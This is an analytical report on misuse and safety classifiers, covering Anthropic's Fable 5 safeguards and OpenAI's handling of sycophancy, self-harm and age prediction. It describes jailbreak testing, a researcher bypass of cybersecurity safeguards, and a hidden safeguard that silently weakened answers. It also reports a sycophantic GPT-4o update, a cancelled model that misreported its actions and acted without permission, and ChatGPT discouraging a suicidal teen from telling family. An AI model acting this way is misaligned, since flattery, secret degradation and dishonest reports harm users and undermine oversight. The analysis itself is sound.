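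This result depends on users not minding removals very much. If removals upset them more, mistakenly removing mild users' posts would matter more to the advertising platform, and it would also want a perfect classifier. In this model, a subscription platform always benefits from greater accuracy because it can charge more for a better service.

Liu and colleagues also compared the written rules of 103 social media platforms. Those funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive rules, as the model predicts. Only two platforms did no moderation, and both relied on subscriptions. These findings support the model only modestly, because a platform may not enforce its written rules, and platforms that choose advertising may differ from the others in many ways.

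The model covers offensive posts, which users can see and respond to by leaving. It applies less well to scams, whose victims often don't recognise them until it is too late. It also leaves out harm to people who don't use the platform, and the money scammers pay for ads. The prediction that subscription platforms want accurate classifiers depends on people knowing what they are paying for. According to the FTC, Match's free users had to subscribe before they could find out whether a message came from a scammer.

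### What liability would change

Legal liability can make a platform take account of harm to others. Under strict liability, the platform pays for all the harm fraudsters do, however careful it was. This can lead it to block too many people, because it receives only a small part of the benefit that honest customers get from the service.

Suppose a platform earns 50 from each small advertiser, and an honest advertiser gains another 950 from its ads. One advertiser in 50 is a fraudster who does 20,000 of harm, and the platform can't tell which one. The expected harm is then 400 per advertiser, while the expected benefit to the platform and honest advertisers is about 980. Serving them all would do more good than harm, but a strictly liable platform would turn them all away, since it would pay an average of 400 per advertiser to earn 50.

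The platform could instead raise its price by 400, and honest advertisers would still pay. Strict liability is therefore most likely to cause over-blocking when a service is free or its customers can't afford to pay more.

Another option is a negligence rule, under which the platform pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court defined reasonable care as banning anyone with at least a 5% probability of fraud, the platform could serve these advertisers, whose probability is 2%, and owe nothing. But the court might find the platform's threshold hard to judge, as with Australia's duty to take reasonable steps.

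Liability has the opposite weakness when a firm can't pay for the harm. Suppose the expected harm is still 400 per advertiser, but now comes from a one-in-50,000 chance of a disaster that costs 20 million. If the platform is worth only 1 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected payment is 20. It will serve the advertiser to earn 50, and it won't spend 30 on a check that would prevent the 400 of expected harm.

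Raising the damages wouldn't help, because the platform already can't pay them. This is one of Shavell's reasons for regulating safety in advance instead of relying only on lawsuits. A government could also require the platform to carry insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to demand the check.

### Reputation, advertisers and users who leave

A company may also be strict because it wants people to trust it. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that rating agencies produce sound ratings because they care about their reputation. It attributes distorted ratings more to regulators' reliance on ratings than to who pays for them.

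But reputation encourages honesty only if the people who choose the inspector want honest results. An inspector can also benefit from a reputation for leniency, because a plant that wants a clean report has reason to look for an auditor known to provide one. The researchers in Gujarat found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, yet false readings were still common under the old system.

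Herpfer and Maturana found that banks accounted for credit rating agencies' conflict of interest when pricing the loans they made. Investors who later bought the loans accounted for it less, and banks were more likely to sell loans where the conflict was greater. An agency may therefore lose little of its reputation among the investors who end up bearing the risk.

Advertisers who don't want their ads next to offensive posts can push a platform to be stricter. Liu and colleagues describe a model by Madio and Quinn (2020) in which this pressure is the platform's only reason to moderate, because offensive content attracts more users overall. The pressure is probably weaker for scam ads, because a shop may never find out that its ad appeared near a scam, and it would lose access to its customers if it stopped advertising.

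The risk of losing users can be a strong reason to moderate. In Liu and colleagues' model, platforms moderate to attract and keep mild users and, if they charge for access, to raise the price people will pay. They therefore moderate in some situations where users as a whole would be better off without moderation. In New York, however, the risk of losing customers made garages more lenient. Drivers could go elsewhere if their cars failed inspection, but the people who breathed the exhaust were not the garages' customers.

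## Claude Fable 5: misuse classifiers that block paying users

Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that it knew would block many harmless requests from paying customers. It accepted these false positives to avoid missing a few dangerous requests. Meta made the opposite trade-off with its 95% rule, tolerating many scammers to avoid banning a few honest advertisers. Over the next six months, Anthropic loosened some of its safeguards, tightened others and exempted certain business customers from one of them. Most of the public evidence about these decisions comes from Anthropic.

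### What the classifiers check

Fable 5 belongs to a class of models unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April 2026, Anthropic offered the first of these models only to selected organisations that defend important software. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it could sell such a model to everyone because separate AI systems would watch for misuse. It also sold the same model under the name Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed, to approved organisations.

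The classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the development of leading AI models. They also screen for attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. They check the model's output as well as the customer's request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they also check the files, search results and saved memories that the model reads, so text the customer didn't type can trigger a block.

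When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model usually answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. At launch, the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next-best model. The customer sees a notice, and in Anthropic's apps the conversation stays with the weaker model until the customer switches back. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get the fallback only if they have set it up themselves.

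Falling back to a weaker model instead of refusing makes false positives cheaper for Anthropic, which lowers its best threshold for blocking. Suppose, with invented figures, that refusing a harmless request costs Anthropic $1 in lost business and answering a harmful one costs it $99. It should then block any request with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. If an answer from the weaker model reduces the lost business to 20 cents, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. The weaker model may also give an attacker some help, which would raise the threshold slightly.

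### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the cybersecurity classifiers treated four kinds of request.

| Kind of request | What Fable 5 did |
|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answered |
| Probably harmless, with a small chance of harm (the safety margin) | Blocked |
| Ambiguous, such as looking for security flaws, which both attackers and defenders do | Blocked |
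| Clearly harmful, such as building a chain of software exploits | Blocked |

The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier wrongly rates as probably harmless. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because someone who gets just past the boundary reaches only the requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic has not published the scores at which its classifiers fire. A company that blocks every request with at least a 1% chance of being harmful is treating one missed harmful request as 99 times as bad as one wrongful block. Meta's rule, by contrast, implies that one wrongful ban is as bad as 19 missed scammers. The two companies could hold similar values and still differ this much, because getting one answer from a weaker model is a much smaller loss than losing an advertising account, and a serious cyberattack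 does more damage than a typical scam.

Tests before launch suggested that the cybersecurity classifiers missed very little. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 concluded that breaking these safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

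### How often Fable 5 blocked harmless requests

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes harmful requests and counts sessions rather than individual requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. If each session contained 50 requests and each request had a 0.1% chance of triggering a block, about 5% of sessions would have at least one block.

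The average also doesn't show who was affected. A rate of 5% could mean that every customer was blocked in one session out of 20, or that one customer in 20 was blocked in every session. Fable 5 users working in biology were closer to the second case, since Anthropic had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports what happened when an anonymous tester gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions in June, 15 from each of eight subjects.

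| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Fable 5 blocked 36% of the 120 questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The tester used Anthropic's coding tool, which returned an error message for each blocked question instead of an answer from the weaker model.

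The tester emphasised that Fable 5 blocked high-school biology more often than virology. With only 15 questions in each subject, that four-question gap could easily be due to chance, but the gap between biology and mathematics is much too large for that. Anthropic had set the classifier to block nearly all biology, so the test doesn't show that it was malfunctioning, even though a blocked question about giraffes was a false positive from the customer's point of view.

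The danger of biological weapons is a good reason to be strictest about biology, but blocking it also probably cost Anthropic few sales. If almost all biology queries triggered a fallback and fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback, biology can't have come up in much more than 5% of sessions.

Customers and commentators complained about the classifiers straight away. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the visible filters seemed quite sensitive and could be frustrating, but that Anthropic had the right to use them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* objects that Anthropic alone decides what risk is acceptable for researchers and security teams worldwide, without any real public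 oversight.

### A safeguard that customers couldn't see

Lambert mainly criticized another safeguard. When Fable 5 detected work on building leading AI models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the customer. Anthropic disclosed this only in a paragraph of its 319-page system card, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Sharon Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers protested within hours and Anthropic gave way the next day. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised. Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with an ordinary fallback and updated the system card on 11 June.

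The advantage of a hidden safeguard is that people trying to get around it can't easily tell where the boundary lies, but honest customers can't tell either. A researcher who gets a notice can rephrase the request, complain or use another company's model, while one who gets a weakened answer without being told may rely on it. Anthropic would also have received few complaints about false positives, making them harder to find and correct.

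This safeguard is also weak evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up rivals who might not have comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for the same research. Blocking rivals may protect Anthropic's sales as well as the public, so its strictness doesn't show which it cared about more. The same is true of its classifier for distillation.

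### The suspension in June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

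Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor, because much weaker models could do the same work and the behaviour was within or close to its safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked that behaviour in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

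The new classifier caused more false positives during routine coding and debugging. These probably affected far more customers than the biology block did, since Anthropic marketed Fable 5 mainly for software engineering. If Anthropic was right that the bypass was harmless, the new classifier prevented little harm and mostly reassured the government.

The episode gave Anthropic a strong financial reason to make its classifiers strict. Nineteen days is about 5% of a year, so a suspension of that length costs roughly 5% of the model's annual sales, assuming sales are steady and customers don't move to other Claude models. A stricter classifier that cost 1% of annual sales would therefore pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such a suspension by about 19 percentage points. Meta, by contrast, expected a fine it could earn back in under eight weeks.

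But a suspension is a poor substitute for making a company pay for the harm it causes, because its cost to the company depends on how the government reacts rather than on how much damage a harmful request does when the classifier misses it. A company that fears suspension will try hardest to prevent the failures that would alarm officials, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

### What changed in the August biology update

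On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) promised far fewer blocks on everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

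A company can reduce false positives by raising its classifier's threshold, but the classifier will then usually miss more dangerous requests. A better classifier can reduce false positives without missing more of them. The next table uses invented figures for 10,000 biology requests, 100 of which are dangerous.

| | Requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
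| At launch | 9,000 | 8,901 | 1 |
| After raising the threshold only | 1,350 | 1,270 | 20 |
| After improving the classifier | 1,350 | 1,251 | 1 |

Fallbacks drop by 85% in both of the last two rows, and customers would hardly notice a difference between them. But the company that only raised its threshold misses 20 times as many dangerous requests.

Anthropic says it rewrote the rules for which requests the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new examples based on those rules. It reported that the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from ambiguous ones, and that the boundary had also moved to permit many more requests.

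The rule change makes the update harder to judge. If Anthropic reclassifies a type of request as harmless, letting those requests through no longer counts as a mistake. The classifier's measured accuracy can then improve even if it is no better at recognising dangerous requests.

The new classifier probably misses at least as many harmful requests as the original, which blocked almost everything and so missed very few. Any increase may be very small, because a classifier that blocks questions about giraffes can allow many more requests before it allows a dangerous one. Anthropic said only that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and ambiguous research, which could mean a miss rate of 0.1% or 10%.

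Anthropic could settle the matter by running the old and new classifiers on the same set of requests and publishing how many dangerous ones each missed. Outside experts would need to label the requests without using either version of Anthropic's rules. The set would also need to be large, because a classifier that misses none of 300 dangerous requests could still have a true miss rate as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 dangerous requests with no misses.

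Anthropic could also separate the two kinds of change by adjusting the old classifier's threshold until it blocked as few harmless requests as the new one. If the new classifier then missed fewer dangerous requests, it would be a real improvement. Anthropic could add results from people trying to get past each version, and check a sample of real requests that scored just below the threshold, as U.S. Bank once did with its alerts. Publishing the overall miss rates would help attackers much less than publishing the dangerous requests themselves.

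### A wider margin with fewer false positives

Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Its *System Card* (2026) says that Anthropic widened the cybersecurity safety margin because the model was more capable, but it also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

A better classifier could explain this combination, but so could two other changes. Fable 5.1 lets every customer look for security flaws in source code, which removes one large category of blocked requests. The system card also defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". Under that definition, blocking a harmless request inside the safety margin doesn't count as a false positive, so widening the margin can't increase the number of false positives. In June, Anthropic had called such blocks false positives.

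The definition may also affect what customers pay. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model produces any output. It says that charging for these requests disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose these categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage.

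Charging for blocked requests makes it expensive to test thousands of them to find the classifier's boundary. But like Meta's penalty bids, it also brings in money from customers the company has wrongly suspected. A university biologist whose request falls inside the safety margin may have to pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer. If Anthropic doesn't count such blocks as false positives, its false positive rate for biology will look low no matter how many biologists it turns away.

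Some professionals can avoid being blocked by proving who they are. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved biologists access to models with more permissive safeguards. Like Meta's advertiser verification, it lets a company learn more about a customer instead of judging each request by its wording. This helps most when harmless and harmful requests look alike, as they do in vaccine research, where scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. However, approval also makes an account more valuable to thieves.

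### Storing customers' data for 30 days

A classifier that looks at one conversation at a time can miss an attacker who splits the work across many conversations or accounts. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is only twice as likely as an honest customer to send each of the requests involved. One such request raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to 0.02%, which is far too low to act on. If the company can link 15 of them, and each is independent evidence, the probability rises to about 77%.

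When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it therefore required every customer to let it store their requests and the model's answers for at least 30 days. This changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their data. It did change the terms for organisations with "zero data retention", meaning Anthropic did not store their conversations. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and said it would also use the data to reduce false positives.

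Many businesses objected, especially in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that they would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Some must also follow rules about who may read legally privileged documents or reports on drug safety.

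On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It lets a business keep its logs in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software still searches the logs for signs of misuse, but it sends any warnings to the customer's staff for review, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

The system wasn't ready, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention in the meantime. It later extended this exemption to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the exemption is temporary, covers only customers' own internal applications, and does not turn off the classifiers that check requests in real time. Anthropic can withdraw it if a customer misuses the model.

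#### What Anthropic gained and gave up

The exemption let banks and hospitals use the model without breaking their own rules, so Anthropic could sell to them again. But until the new system is running, Anthropic can't review an exempt customer's earlier conversations. In the example above, it would see 15 separate requests, each with a 0.02% probability of coming from an attacker. It also loses some of the data it wanted for correcting false positives.

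Anthropic had argued that this kind of detection requires storing data for a meaningful period, yet it lifted the retention requirement before the replacement was available. This is the clearest sign in this case of commercial pressure loosening a safeguard. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pushback from business customers. Customers also had an alternative at OpenAI, which had introduced a similar system of customer-held storage the month before, according to The Stack.

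A defender of the decision could reply that a large bank is an unlikely attacker and already monitors its staff closely, so an exempt customer might pose less risk than an ordinary one, even without stored logs. This argument is stronger than Meta's case for leniency towards agencies whose accounts had repeatedly broken its rules. However, Anthropic reports that attackers have stolen businesses' login credentials, and the argument is weaker against this risk because a thief gets any exemption the real customer has.

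The permanent system has a different weakness, which appears when a customer's own employee or AI agent attacks an outsider. A customer has good reason to act on a warning about stolen credentials, because their use harms the customer too, but it may prefer to deal quietly with an attack from inside the company. It would then be reviewing evidence against itself. This is a milder version of the problem in Gujarat, where polluting plants chose and paid their own auditors.

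The customer's staff know whether a suspicious request came from the company's own security team, so they can clear it in minutes when an outsider might have to guess. But they also have to keep up with the warnings. Help Net Security notes that the customer has to staff the alert queue, and U.S. Bank's history shows the risk of limiting reviews to what the staff a company wants to pay for can handle.

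Anthropic has not said over how long a period its software searches for patterns, so it is unclear whether an attacker could avoid detection by spacing out requests. It also did not explain in its announcement whether the software can connect activity across customers. If it can't, an attacker could spread requests over several companies' stolen accounts. More than 100 customers advised Anthropic on the design, but Help Net Security describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers, and the people an attack would harm had no comparable role.

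### Holding back new models

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers still fell short of what Anthropic thinks stronger models need, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The pause delayed some launches. In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model.

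Anthropic had made the opposite choice in June. It estimated that waiting for a precise biology classifier would delay Fable 5's launch by weeks or months, so it released the model with a very broad one and earned revenue from customers in every other field. Holding a model back gives up all the additional revenue it would have brought in, so the November pause is better evidence than the June release that Anthropic will sacrifice sales for safety.

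Anthropic could presumably have widened the safety margin again and released the new models, but that would not have helped if its main worry was jailbreaks that get past the classifiers altogether. A wider margin around cybersecurity would also block more ordinary programming, and at some point customers would have little reason to pay for the stronger model. Amodei didn't say in his short explanation which of these problems Anthropic faced.

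The pause's cost in sales is unknown. Amodei called such delays "costly" and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had given up revenue "at many points", but gave no figure for the pause. The loss depends mostly on whether customers stay. If they keep paying for Fable 5.2 and upgrade later, Anthropic loses only the extra revenue from a few weeks or months, but customers who move to a competitor may not come back.

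Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). That doesn't prove the pause cost Anthropic nothing, because the essay contained much other news and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the weekend. Anthropic could also afford to wait. Eleven days earlier, it had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

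Amodei did not name the models Anthropic was holding back or describe the standard its classifiers had to meet. Without a published standard, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic releases the models because its classifiers have improved or because waiting has become too expensive.

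## ChatGPT: detecting distress and telling minors from adults

Anthropic's misuse classifiers mostly protect people who aren't its customers. OpenAI also has to judge when its chatbot, ChatGPT, is harming its own users, who include suicidal people and children. A user in trouble may value the conversations that are harming them, so harmful conversations can score well on measures of customer satisfaction.

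### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update three days after it had reached everyone. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

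OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting them to produce more high-scoring answers. For this update, it added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that, together with other changes, this score weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI could have stopped the update before launch. Its standard tests looked good, as did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. But some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to check their impressions against, so it had to decide how much weight to give them. It released the update because users liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call".

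Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that people who tried a new version of ChatGPT were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that that version was too eager to keep the conversation going.

An A/B test detects a small gain in use much more easily than a rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that 100,000 people try each version. A rise from 50% to 51% in the share who return daily would be too large to be chance, but a rise of a fifth in the number with those signs, from 70 to 84, could easily be chance. OpenAI would also have to look for the signs, and in early 2025 it wasn't searching conversations for them.

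OpenAI withdrew the update after users mocked it in public. It went back to its March version, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. The company didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. In response to complaints, OpenAI had removed the version that annoyed people most, but it left a milder one in place until August, when GPT-5 became the default.

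### Pressure to raise daily use

GPT-5 was less flattering and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the announcement linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

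OpenAI looks at whether people return to ChatGPT as evidence that it is useful, according to Hannah Wong, a company spokesperson. People return to most products because they are useful, but they also return to a chatbot because they have come to depend on it, and the return rate includes both. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

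The memo shows commercial pressure, but not that OpenAI loosened a particular safeguard to meet its target. There is also evidence in the other direction. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company cancelled the model, which it had planned to release the next month. The model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Customers who give a model access to their computers dislike these faults too, so the decision only partly tests whether OpenAI would hold back a model that users loved.

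### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm content, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. The family's *First Amended Complaint* says OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never stopped it. ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him information that helped him plan his death.

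The allegation seems to conflict with the finding that OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm. Both could be true if software scored the messages but nobody acted on the scores. U.S. Bank's software similarly gave high scores to accounts that no investigator looked at.

The family also alleges that OpenAI used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI may have expected copyright owners to sue. A more sympathetic explanation is that cutting off a suicidal person might hurt them, while refusing to reproduce a song hurts nobody.

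In October 2025, the family added a claim that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before Adam's death to "prioritize engagement". TIME (2025) reported that this changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. The family said OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT to continue conversations about self-harm and had made avoiding encouragement of self-harm a secondary instruction.

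OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. OpenAI's count and the family's could both be correct. Even if 100 of those directions each answered a different flagged message, up to 277 flagged messages would have received none. A referral to a crisis line also doesn't undo harmful advice in another reply.

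The Raine case was still at an early stage in the second half of 2026. In February, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among them. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

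More suits followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four new private cases that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the coordinated proceeding. Eight state attorneys general sued in their own courts on the same day, as Florida had done in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement.

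### Flagging a message and acting on it

A company can flag a message at a low score but require much stronger evidence before doing anything drastic. Elkan's formula gives a separate threshold for each response, based on how much that response would help a person in danger and how much it would harm someone who isn't. The figures in this table are invented.

| Response | Harm to someone not in danger | Benefit to someone in danger | Threshold |
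|---|---|---|---|
| Show a crisis line | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Have an employee read the chat | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| Alert a parent | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Call the police | 600 | 400 | 60% |

The last column gives the probability that the person is in danger. The moderation scores in the Raine case, as the family describes them, instead measure whether a message contains self-harm content. A student who is in no danger could score 95% with an essay about a novel, so a high score alone doesn't justify calling the police. Showing a crisis line requires very little evidence, and OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT often showed one.

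The number of flags matters as well as each flag's score, as with Meta's strikes against advertisers. Someone writing a novel could set off dozens of flags without being in danger, but hundreds over several months are a good reason for an employee to read the conversation and check.

OpenAI has acknowledged weaknesses that make this kind of review more important. After the Raines sued, it said its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It also described cases in which "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", as quoted in Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*.

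Severe distress is rare, which limits how forcefully a company can respond to a single flag. OpenAI's 0.07% was about 560,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. A classifier that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 8.6 million people, and only one in 15 of those flagged would show signs of severe distress.

Since the suit, OpenAI has begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and it can alert parents whose accounts are linked to a child's. It now takes some of the stronger steps for users it knows are minors that it doesn't take for adults.

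### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

In January 2026, OpenAI began using a classifier to estimate whether each ChatGPT user is under 18. This is a more direct example of a threshold than the moderation system, because the result determines which version of ChatGPT the user gets. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals: the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how they use ChatGPT over time. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the classifier may also consider the general topics the user discusses.

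Users classified as under 18 get a version of ChatGPT that limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous viral challenges and content promoting unhealthy dieting. OpenAI relaunched this version as ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with tighter rules on self-harm and a ban on the chatbot suggesting it has feelings for the user, according to Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*.

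When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, or has incomplete information, it defaults to the safer version. It doesn't say in either document how unsure it has to be to do this. Suppose giving a minor the adult version is nine times as bad as giving an adult the teen version until they can prove their age. By Elkan's formula, OpenAI should then give the teen version to anyone with at least a 10% chance of being a minor.

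An adult placed in the teen version by mistake can appeal through Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives the person's date of birth or estimated age, but not the selfie or document. If the check succeeds, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops estimating that user's age. Someone who had the adult version can lose it if the estimate changes, but keeps the account and gets an email explaining how to verify their age.

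Like Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model, the appeal reduces the harm from a false positive and so justifies a lower threshold. But adults still complained soon after the launch that ChatGPT was treating them as teenagers and that proving otherwise invaded their privacy, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

Appeals also show OpenAI mostly one kind of mistake. An adult placed in the teen version has a reason to appeal, but a 15-year-old placed in the adult version usually doesn't. A company that adjusted its classifier based on appeals would gradually let more minors through. It could correct for this by asking a random sample of users who scored just below the threshold to verify their age, much as U.S. Bank once sampled alerts just outside its limit.

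Advertising adds to the incentive to be lenient, because OpenAI doesn't show ads in the teen version. It can lose ad revenue when it mistakes an adult for a minor, and can earn some from the opposite mistake.

### What a 12% error rate means

At one point, the age classifier misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to The Wall Street Journal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18. At that error rate, about 12 million of them would get the adult version.

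The true number could have been lower, because users who say they are under 18 when they sign up get the teen version automatically. If half of the 100 million had done so and the 12% applied only to the rest, OpenAI would have misclassified 6 million. The error rate may also have fallen since. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI told the Journal its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

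A classifier can make this many mistakes and still look accurate. If 700 million adults also use ChatGPT each week and all of them get the adult version, the 12 million minors make up only 1.7% of that version's users. OpenAI could truthfully say that more than 98% of the users it treats as adults are adults.

The next table shows what lowering the threshold might do. Only the 12% is a reported figure.

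| Threshold | Minors who get the adult version | Adults who get the teen version |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 12 million (12%) | 14 million (2%) |
| Lower | 6 million (6%) | 42 million (6%) |

The lower threshold protects 6 million more minors but misclassifies 28 million more adults as minors, or nearly five adults for each minor. It is the better choice if treating a minor as an adult is nine times as bad as treating an adult as a minor. A company that looked mainly at complaints and advertising revenue would probably choose the higher threshold.

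Placing a teenager in the teen version of ChatGPT helps only if its safeguards work. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a child safety group, rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The group found that some of the promised safeguards weren't working (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

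### Why OpenAI shelved the adult mode

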